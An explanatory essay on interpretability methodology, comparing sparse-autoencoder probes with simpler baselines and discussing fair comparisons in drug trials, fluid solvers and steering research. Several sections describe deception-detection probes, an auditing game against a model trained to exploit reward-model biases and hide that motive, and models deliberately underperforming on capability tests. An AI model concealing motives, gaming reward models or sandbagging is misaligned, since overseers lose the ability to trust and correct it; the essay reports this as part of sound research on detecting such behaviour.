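When testing a detector, the inert control is guessing, and the usual simple baseline is a linear probe. *AxBench* included both, and the probe scored 0.940 at detection, compared with 0.695 for the SAE. But that test covered only concepts taken from SAE feature descriptions, in mostly machine-written text.

### Guessing and logistic regression

A detector that ignores the activations and scores texts at random has an AUROC of 0.5, however common the property is. Accuracy has no such fixed baseline. If 1 message in 100 is harmful, a detector that never flags a message is right 99% of the time.

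On a finite test, a useless detector will rarely score exactly 0.5. With $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, its AUROC typically misses 0.5 by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

which is 0.06 for 50 examples of each kind and 0.013 for 1,000 of each. A score well outside that range is evidence that the activations contain some information about the property. This is a low bar, since a simple word count reached 0.914 in *AxBench*.

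The natural cheap rival is logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe. It turns the probe's score into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. With a thousand examples this takes seconds.

An SAE computes its features from the same activations $x$, so a probe on those features has no information that logistic regression lacks. The features could still give the probe a better starting point. If one SAE feature already responds to living rooms, a few examples may be enough to find it, whereas logistic regression has to set 3,584 weights for the larger Gemma 2 model. This advantage should help most when the training examples are few, imbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the texts the detector will be used on.

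### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They ran the main experiments on layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model with the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe read the activations at the last token of the text.

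The SAE probes had five rivals, all working directly on the activations:

- Logistic regression.
- Logistic regression on only the main directions of variation in the activations.
- Nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples.
- XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.
- A small neural network.

The researchers tried ten settings for each. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted logistic regression to those features alone. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

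| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
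| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain |
| Changed distribution | Test texts unlike the training texts, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

The probes failed on changed texts partly because they relied on some irrelevant features, and partly because even the relevant features often stopped working. One SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. The researchers also asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on two of the three tasks they tried, by 0.024 and 0.052, but most of the drop on changed texts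 remained.

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

The toolkit comparison is an add-on design, with ordinary probes as the standard treatment and SAE probes as the new drug. Kantamneni and colleagues call it the "quiver of arrows". They imagine someone who trains several probes, compares them on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and uses whichever does best. If $B$ is the set of ordinary probes and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

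$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B \cup S\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B\big)$$

where "best" means best on the validation data. The test data play no part in the choice.

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.92. A researcher who has both will use the SAE probe. If logistic regression then scores 0.91 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.88, having the SAE probe has lowered the researcher's test score by 0.03. A researcher who chose by test score would never see such a loss, and would credit the SAE with an improvement on every dataset where it happened to score higher.

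With ample data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions, SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but average test performance still did not improve. The lack of improvement was therefore not due to the toolkit never selecting SAE probes.

The comparison lacks a placebo. Adding any probes to the toolkit, even useless ones, raises the chance of selecting one because of a lucky validation score, which can lower the test result. The toolkit without SAEs had fewer candidates, so it was less exposed to this problem. Adding random-feature probes to the toolkit without SAEs, equal in number to the SAE probes, would show how much of the slight fall came from having more candidates. This matters for judging whether SAE features contain anything of value, but it matters less to someone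 deciding what to use, because a bad choice hurts their results whatever the cause.

The toolkit uses one probe at a time, so it can't benefit from two probes that make different mistakes. Averaging an SAE probe's score with an ordinary probe's would test whether combining them helps.

For label noise and changed distributions, the researchers instead compared the methods directly. Choosing a method by validation score only works if the validation data resemble the test data, and here they didn't. With half the labels flipped, for example, the validation labels are pure noise. A direct comparison is reasonable in these conditions, but it only tests which single method is better, not whether the SAE probe adds anything to logistic regression.

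### How the early advantages disappeared

The group first described the project in a forum post that was favourable to SAEs. On more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best ordinary probe in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size. With fewer than 34 training examples, they won 35% of the time. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. In the post, the group recommended adding SAE probes to the toolkit. In the later paper, which used more datasets and stricter comparisons, the group concluded that SAE probes did not help.

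SAE probes lost their advantage with scarce data because the researchers changed the test, not because they added a stronger baseline. The probes had their largest wins when data were scarce, but also their largest losses. Winning 35% of the time is useful only if one can predict which cases those will be, and a validation score based on a handful of examples is a poor guide. The toolkit comparison measured how well choosing a probe by validation score worked, and found no average gain from including SAE probes.

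It's less clear why the advantage with noisy labels disappeared, because the baseline was logistic regression both times. In the post, the researchers used an SAE with one million features and kept 100 of them. In the paper, they used one with about 16,000 features, kept 128 and tested more datasets. Any of these changes could have removed the advantage. It may therefore depend on the particular SAE, which would still make it hard to rely on.

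In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset when both read the whole text instead of only its last token. Both probes used max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each SAE feature, or each raw dimension for the ordinary probe, reaches anywhere in the text. Max-pooling suits SAE features, since a feature that responds to living rooms, for example, is informative wherever in the text it responds, but it suits raw dimensions badly because a single dimension usually means little by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes performed poorly with max-pooling, so the SAE probes had been compared with a weak baseline.

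They built a stronger one, an attention-based probe, which learns which tokens to read:

$$s = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{u} e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The direction $v$ detects the property at each token $t$, and the direction $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ that token gets. The weights add up to 1. This is still a small classifier, with two directions to learn instead of one.

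On 60 randomly selected datasets, SAE probes reading only the last token beat the ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE features raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers added the attention-based probe and let both sides choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. The attention-based probe thus removed more than half of the apparent advantage, a difference of only about six datasets.

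Plain logistic regression could also find faults in data, which removed most of the SAE's third advantage. In a collection of human and machine-written texts, one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about writing. The researchers later found the same fault without an SAE by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation.

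Another feature drew attention to errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. Many sentences that the feature marked as ungrammatical looked wrong, although they were labelled grammatical. Logistic regression identified such sentences too. The researchers then took a majority vote of three large language models on each of 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from the original label in 25% of cases.

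The SAE's one remaining apparent advantage was that the single feature was right more often than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. A classifier that fits the original labels loosely will do better where those labels are wrong. Even a coin toss would get half of the mislabelled sentences right, compared with none for a classifier that reproduced the original labels.

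SAEs were still convenient for this work because many features already have public descriptions. An SAE can also separate several faults in one dataset, while a single ordinary probe mixes them. AUROC doesn't measure either benefit, so measuring them would require a different test, such as counting how many planted faults a person finds in an hour with each tool.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting requests for harmful help from the activations of the chat version of the larger Gemma 2 model. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data and so would handle unfamiliar prompts better.

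The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as count the words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks.

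An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Probes using one SAE feature were much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes using more features (about 20, according to the team's summary) did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. This was the reverse of what the team had predicted.

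The team checked whether the SAEs had been at a disadvantage because their training data contained no real chats. Training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the activations as the SAE rebuilt them, to see whether the SAE had thrown away relevant information. These are the losses in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activations:

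| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about 1 pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, instead of 1 in 1,000. This probe wasn't restricted to a few features, so sparsity in the probe can't explain the loss. The SAE's reconstructed activations lacked something that matters for unfamiliar prompts.

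The linear probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse but had almost no room to show that they were better. The linear probe also got some help from the SAE. Smith and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that responded to question marks, and realized that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. They acknowledge that an ordinary probe trained on the uncleaned data might have generalized less well, but think they could have found the faults without an SAE given more time.

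The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. It planned to explore other subjects, including how models change during training and how to interpret models trained to deceive. The team said it would not have changed direction because of the harmful-request result alone, and pointed to other disappointing results, including those of Kantamneni's group and *AxBench*. It still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and faulty data.

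### A language model that reads the transcript

A linear probe is a simple baseline for an SAE, but both need access to the model's activations. A developer could instead use only the text, by giving a language model the transcript and asking whether it contains the property. If this works as well, the developer may not need to look inside the model being tested.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for telling a model's honest responses from its deceptive ones. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the work, also had GPT-4o judge from the transcripts whether the model had responded deceptively, and the best probes did about as well.

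The two methods tied, and both worked, since they did far better than guessing. The tie slightly favours the text reader, because the researchers had spent more effort improving the probes than the question they put to GPT-4o. However, the probe takes much less compute to run, because it needs only a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed, while the text reader requires a second language model to process every response.

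A probe takes little compute, so it could screen every response and pass suspicious ones to a reader. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Roughly 1 flag in 11 would be correct. Many of the mistakes might be easy for a reader to spot. In one known failure, the probe reacted to honest confessions of earlier deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that such probes are promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

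To measure how much the activations would add to what the reader already knows, researchers need another add-on design that compares a reader given the transcript and the probe's scores with a reader given only the transcript. Combining the probe with the reader could beat either alone if they miss different cases, but if they miss the same cases, the probe saves money without adding information.

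Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which probes equalled or beat text readers at several tasks, including catching models that respond to unsafe requests with deliberately false answers and predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be safe. But it also cites a study in which tools that read activations did not make an AI agent better at auditing other models.

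### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

In 2026 Anthropic reported a case in which a tool for reading activations did beat agents that lacked it. The tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It resembles an SAE, but represents each activation as a passage of text instead of a list of features. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training reduces the error

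$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Both models begin as copies of the model under study. They first practise on summaries written by another model, which helps to keep the text readable.

The researchers tested NLAs in an auditing game whose target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target. The agent won if its report established that the target knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

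All the agents could question the target. In the runs without access to its training data, some baseline agents had no other tool, and others also had a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers trained the SAE and the natural language autoencoder (NLA) at the same layer, on generic text that did not include the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and agents without one won less than 3%.

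The baseline was therefore a capable text reader that could ask its own follow-up questions and sometimes had a competing interpretability tool. Beating it is better evidence that the NLA is useful than beating guesswork would be. But the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had noticed, such as the chocolate, to its cause.

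The result also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search all of the target's training data, NLAs still improved their success rate. When they could search only the pretraining data, the text used in the first stage of training, an NLA gave no benefit. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with access to all the data, because those agents mostly searched the data from later training stages. Ordinary text search was a very strong baseline here, but only when the agents had the right data and searched the right part of it.

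Two choices may have favoured the NLA. The researchers picked a layer where earlier work had already found features for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the previous version had undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, and they checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand, but agents limited to conversation could not earn that credit.

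It is also unclear how much the successful explanations depended on the activations. The model that writes them starts as a copy of the target, so its weights already contain knowledge of the fictional study, and it might mention reward-model bias whatever activation it receives. A suitable inert control would be to feed it activations from unrelated text or from a version of Haiku without the hidden motive. If it mentioned the bias just as often, the tool could still help an auditor, but it would be drawing on knowledge in the copy's weights rather than decoding the target's activations.

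NLAs also take a lot of compute. The main stage of training one for a 27-billion-weight Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. A linear probe can score every token of a long conversation with less compute than one of those explanations takes. But a probe can only detect something that researchers have already thought of and labelled, and the auditing agents didn't know what they were looking for.

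### When the text is enough

The advantage in auditing games has not carried over to more ordinary questions about behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could predict how editing another model's prompt would change that model's behaviour. None of three activation-based tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, either for the two models in the main experiment or for a third trained to reason at length.

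The researchers revised the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 tune prompts and settings overnight, but neither effort improved the tools' results. The same kinds of tools had been clearly useful in games where the target had narrow, specially trained behaviours. One reason for the difference may be that the tools show what a model is representing but seldom what is causing its behaviour. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

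How much a tool adds also depends on the reader. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to infer from documents a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the document itself. This suggests that the activations held information Qwen could not readily report.

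Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either version of Qwen just by reading the documents. Anyone who only wanted the answers would use Opus and ignore the activations. An auditor studying Qwen might do the same, but an auditor studying the most capable model available has no stronger model to use. Repeating the experiment on such a model would require different questions that the model can't answer from the text but whose answers might still affect how it predicts the next word.

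## Making the cheap rival strong and the contest fair

One apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank by more than half when Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes learn which tokens to read and left the SAE probes unchanged. A new method can therefore look good because its rival is weak. This can happen without dishonesty, since researchers may spend weeks adjusting their own method and then run the competing one once with its default settings.

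### Weak comparators in drug trials

Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's. In 2006, Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They hid the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts the favoured drug was the sponsor's.

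These results cannot all be right, because rival companies tested the same pairs of drugs and reached opposite conclusions. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that Eli Lilly funded five trials of its olanzapine against Janssen's risperidone, and olanzapine came out ahead in all five.

Two of the reviewers then read the full reports and found several possible sources of bias, including the doses. By the mid-1990s, studies had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Some later trials still allowed 12 mg, and competitors consistently used higher doses than risperidone's manufacturer did. Trials involving olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. A dose that is too high can therefore put a comparator at a disadvantage, as can one that is too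 low. Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of this changed the results.

*Sponsorship, Antidepressant Dose, and Outcome in Major Depressive Disorder* (Sinyor, 2012) found a similar imbalance in 60 comparisons of antidepressants. The sponsor's drug had the relatively higher dose in 22 of them and the competitor's drug in 3. When the sponsor's drug had the higher dose, the odds of remission were 28% higher on it than on the competitor's drug.

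However, doses are probably not the main reason sponsors win. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funding. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only 1 of 3 with other funding. On average, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. Doses, trial lengths and patients were similar whoever paid, and most of the gap came from companies leaving unfavourable trials unpublished. Oostrom also found that companies choose worse drugs to compare with, but the 49% figure excludes this effect because it holds the comparison drug fixed.

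The antifungal drug amphotericin B is a clearer case of a comparator given badly. The gut absorbs it poorly, so doctors usually give it through a vein. *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (Johansen and Gotzsche, 1999) reviewed trials in cancer patients with too few infection-fighting white blood cells. Of the patients in trials that compared amphotericin B with a placebo, 86% were in trials that gave it through a vein. When it was the comparator for a newer drug, fluconazole, 79% of the patients were assigned to take it by mouth.

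Three large trials, with 43% of the patients, also combined the results for amphotericin B with those for nystatin, which was no better than a placebo. Suppose 80 patients in 100 stay free of infection on amphotericin B and 60 in 100 on nystatin. If the groups are equal in size, the combined figure is 70, so a new drug that protects 75 will seem to beat the standard treatment. In the actual trials, fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects, but the trials mostly did not test properly given amphotericin B. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that fluconazole is as good as amphotericin B given properly.

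*Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) describes a different problem in a later trial of another antifungal, voriconazole. Patients took voriconazole for 77 days on average and amphotericin B for only 10. This difference would be a real disadvantage of amphotericin B if patients stopped early because they couldn't tolerate it, but the trial didn't require the extra fluids, salts and premedication that doctors advise for reducing its side effects, so nobody can tell how long patients would have stayed on it with proper care. The reviewers checked 18 articles that cited the trial's main conclusions, and none criticised its design.

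### Fast solvers for fluid equations

Machine learning research has also used weak comparators, and the best-documented case comes from physics. Scientists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. Standard programs divide space into a grid and approximate the solution. A finer grid is more accurate but slower. Some researchers train neural networks to produce the solution faster.

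In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the speed of that approach with a standard method's. They left out one popular type of network that was already known to be slower. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported beating the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

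An article passed if it followed two rules. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many articles compared a rough neural solution with a highly accurate standard one, even though the standard program could also have run faster at lower accuracy. In a two-dimensional simulation, halving the number of grid points in each direction and the number of time steps cuts the work to about an eighth, so without this rule the same program could appear many times faster just because it was run at lower accuracy. The second rule was to use an efficient standard method, since the best programs can be orders of magnitude faster than others for the same problem.

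McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One of the most cited networks, described as up to 1,000 times faster, was 7 times faster than the stronger baseline. Another had a reported advantage of up to 12 times but was between 35 and 500 times slower than the stronger baseline. The ten articles were not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited work on relatively simple problems. The 79% figure is more reliable because it covers every article they found, and they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. It still depends on their judgement of which standard methods are efficient.

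As in drug trials, the literature had unreported losses as well as weak comparators. Even a fair comparator can do little for a research field if nobody publishes the results in which it beats the new method. Only 4 of the 82 articles reported doing worse than the standard method. In a random sample of 60 articles about the slower type of network, the reviewers found only 7 that gave its efficiency relative to standard methods.

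### A prompting arm with no instruction

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used an SAE to improve steering vectors made from only 50 pairs of examples. They first made a vector in the usual way and listed the SAE features that were more active in the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini read a description of each feature and decided whether it was relevant to the behaviour. On average, 104 features were irrelevant and about 8 were relevant. The researchers subtracted the irrelevant ones from the vector and added relevant ones that the examples had missed:

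$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

They used the result to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards five behaviours, with 50 test questions for each. These are the shares of answers that showed the intended behaviour:

| Behaviour | "Original prompt" | Ordinary steering vector | LoRA | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 2% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Accepting correction | 88% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
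| Making things up | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 24% | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| Accepting shutdown | 72% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

The paper lists the first of these arms as a "prompting-based" method, but its system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The main text and appendices include no prompt telling the model to flatter, accept correction or do any of the other things being measured.

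That arm is an inert control used where a rival method belongs. Flattery rose from 1 answer in 50 to 17 in 50, so the refined vector clearly had an effect. But the result isn't evidence that the vector works better than prompting, because nobody prompted the model to flatter. A reader who saw only the label in the table could easily think the vector had beaten prompting.

To sort the features, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a definition of sycophancy as responses that put agreeing with the user ahead of honest and accurate information. They could have turned that definition into a real instruction for Llama and tested it on the same questions. The prompting arm received no written description of the behaviour, even though the steering method benefited from one.

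### What to equalize

A fair comparison gives both methods the same chance to do well. The most important factors are tuning effort, labelled data, compute, access to the model's internals, and damage to the model's other abilities.

Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much tuning affects comparisons between optimizers, the rules for changing a language model's weights at each training step. Other researchers had described alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimizer, as 1.4 to 2 times faster. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion.

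Tuning methods equally can require different settings for each. Wen and colleagues point out that the best settings for one optimizer may be bad for another, and the same applies to steering. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared SAE steering with three simpler directions, using the same range of steering factors for all of them. That is better than tuning only the new method, but the same factor can be a strong push for one direction and a weak push for another. It is safer to give each method its own range, with the same number of attempts and the same tuning questions.

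A paper's description of its settings often shows unequal tuning. It may describe a search for its own method but give the rival a single value, a default, or nothing at all. Wang and colleagues tuned four settings of their method separately for each behaviour. For one behaviour, accepting correction, they published the success rates for 25 combinations of two of those settings. The rates average 90.4%, only slightly above the untouched model's 88%. The headline score of 98% is the highest of the 25, and only three combinations beat LoRA's 94%. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of questions for tuning. If the researchers chose the settings using the 50 test questions, part of the advantage over LoRA is probably luck.

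A new method often learns from labelled examples that its baseline never receives. To match SAE features to topics, Jørgensen and Hansen used forum posts that people had tagged, but they based the baseline prompt only on the topic's name. The posts could have helped the prompt too, either as worked examples or as a way to choose between wordings. Readers can spot this imbalance by checking whether the paper describes a dataset for the method but not for the baseline.

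The format of the data matters as well as the amount. Wang and colleagues say that their vectors work better when the example's answer is in the user's message instead of the model's reply. Their ordinary steering vector apparently used examples with the answer in the reply. If so, part of the refined vector's lead comes from the format and not from the SAE. They also trained their LoRA model on multiple-choice questions but tested it on open-ended ones, and it sometimes replied in multiple-choice form. Training it on open-ended answers would have made it a stronger baseline.

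**Computing.** McGreivy and Hakim note that comparisons of solving speed often leave out the computation needed to generate data and train the network. A steering paper would make the same omission if it reported the computation per answer but not the computation used to make the vector or train the SAE.

Counting everything can favour either side, depending on how often people use the method. A prompt costs nothing to set up, but the model has to process it again in each conversation. If setting up a vector takes $F$ tokens of processing, and a prompt adds $p$ tokens to each conversation, the vector becomes cheaper after about

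$$n = \frac{F}{p}$$

conversations. Suppose a researcher makes a vector from 144 examples of 200 tokens each, then tests 20 steering factors on 20 questions with answers of 200 tokens. That comes to 108,800 tokens. Compared with a 93-token prompt, the vector pays for itself after about 1,170 conversations. The true number would be higher if the company stores the processed prompt and reuses it, and far higher if the researcher also had to train an SAE.

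**Access to internals.** Steering needs access to a model's activations, but prompting does not. It's useful to compare a steering method with baselines that have the same access, such as an averaged difference vector or LoRA, to test whether it makes good use of the activations. Adding a baseline that needs no access, such as prompting, tests whether using the activations was necessary.

A results table with only one kind of baseline is a warning sign. In Wang and colleagues' table, every baseline except LoRA and the "original prompt" is another way of steering activations. The opposite mistake is to compare a small steered model with a large commercial model that is given an instruction, because the result then depends on the models as well as the methods.

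**Damage to other abilities.** Researchers can nearly always get more of a behaviour from a steering vector if they accept severe damage to the model's other abilities. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's score on a general knowledge test, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Some features also had unexpected effects within that range. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

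The remedy resembles the first rule for fluid solvers, which is to compare methods at equal accuracy. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on the damage before choosing a steering factor. For each factor $\alpha$, Raj measured the change in accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and took the lower end $L_k(\alpha)$ of the confidence interval for each test $k$. A factor was allowed only if

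$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj picked the allowed factor with the largest effect on behaviour, fixed it, and tested it on new questions. At the 1-point limit, 37.5% of the chosen vectors still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

The low figure at the 1-point limit may partly reflect noise. If a harmless vector changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still reaches about −1 point. A strict limit therefore needs a large test. Even the vectors that passed could damage abilities that the three tests did not cover.

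The same limit can apply to a written instruction. Suppose an instruction reduces flattery to 30 answers in 100 and lowers the model's accuracy by 1 point. A steering vector reduces flattery to 45 answers in 100 when it lowers accuracy by 1 point, or to 25 when it lowers accuracy by 5. The vector wins if the researcher ignores the lost accuracy, but loses at the 1-point limit. Readers can't see this trade-off in a paper that reports only the target behaviour or uses a narrow measure of quality. Wang and colleagues, for example, measured how repetitive the text was, which would not show whether a fluent model had become worse at arithmetic.

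### Whether prompting is an unfair rival

Even a comparison that is equal in all these respects may seem to favour prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that developers have already trained the model to follow instructions, so a prompt benefits from a long and expensive training process, while a steering vector may be based on a hundred examples. On this view, prompting wins because of this earlier training, and the comparison reveals little about how good an idea steering is.

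The reply is that someone who wants a less flattering chatbot already has a model that follows instructions, and gains nothing by ignoring that option. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves accept that the strength of prompting matters for most practical applications. Standard fluid solvers have a similar advantage, since mathematicians have spent decades improving them. McGreivy and Hakim still require new methods to be compared with the fast ones, because those are what an engineer would use.

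Steering also benefits from the same training. Researchers usually steer chat models and give credit for answers that are fluent and relevant to the question. Developers have already trained chat models to answer this way, so the steering vector only has to add the concept without making the answers less fluent or relevant.

Some comparisons have given steering an advantage over prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best of 20 strengths for each SAE feature, but chose nothing for the prompts because there are "no parameters to select for prompting". The wording of a prompt is also a setting, so trying 20 wordings on the same tuning questions would have been a closer match. Prompting can also be beaten, since Heyman and Vandeputte reported scores above those of the prompts on *AxBench*.

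The objection is stronger when the claim is about steering in general rather than about which method to use today. In that case, researchers could run the comparison on a model before its chat training. Few-shot prompting would be the natural baseline, because such a model can continue a pattern of examples even if it does not reliably follow instructions. They could also compare the vector with a LoRA correction trained on the same starting model with the same examples.

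### When an instruction is the wrong rival

In some experiments, a written instruction is an unsuitable baseline for reasons unrelated to fairness. These experiments still need a strong baseline, but it has to use a different method.

*The model may not comply.* Anthropic trained its version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to conceal a motive, so telling that model to be open about its motives would be a weak baseline for judging any other method. Similarly, a model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities and ignore a request to try its best. Finetuning on the same examples used to make the steering vector, for example with LoRA, is a better baseline because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The instruction is still worth running as an extra arm, to check whether the model ignores it.

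*Nobody knows the concept in advance.* An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model cannot write an instruction about it. A tool that lists unusual SAE features or describes activations in words should therefore be compared with a capable language model that has the same budget but no access to the activations. This baseline should be able to question the audited model, read its transcripts and search whatever training data the tool's user can search. Its task should be open-ended, such as finding any behaviour that a developer would not expect. The comparison is unfair if the baseline receives a list of suspects, which makes its task easier than the tool's, or a single vague question, which makes it harder.

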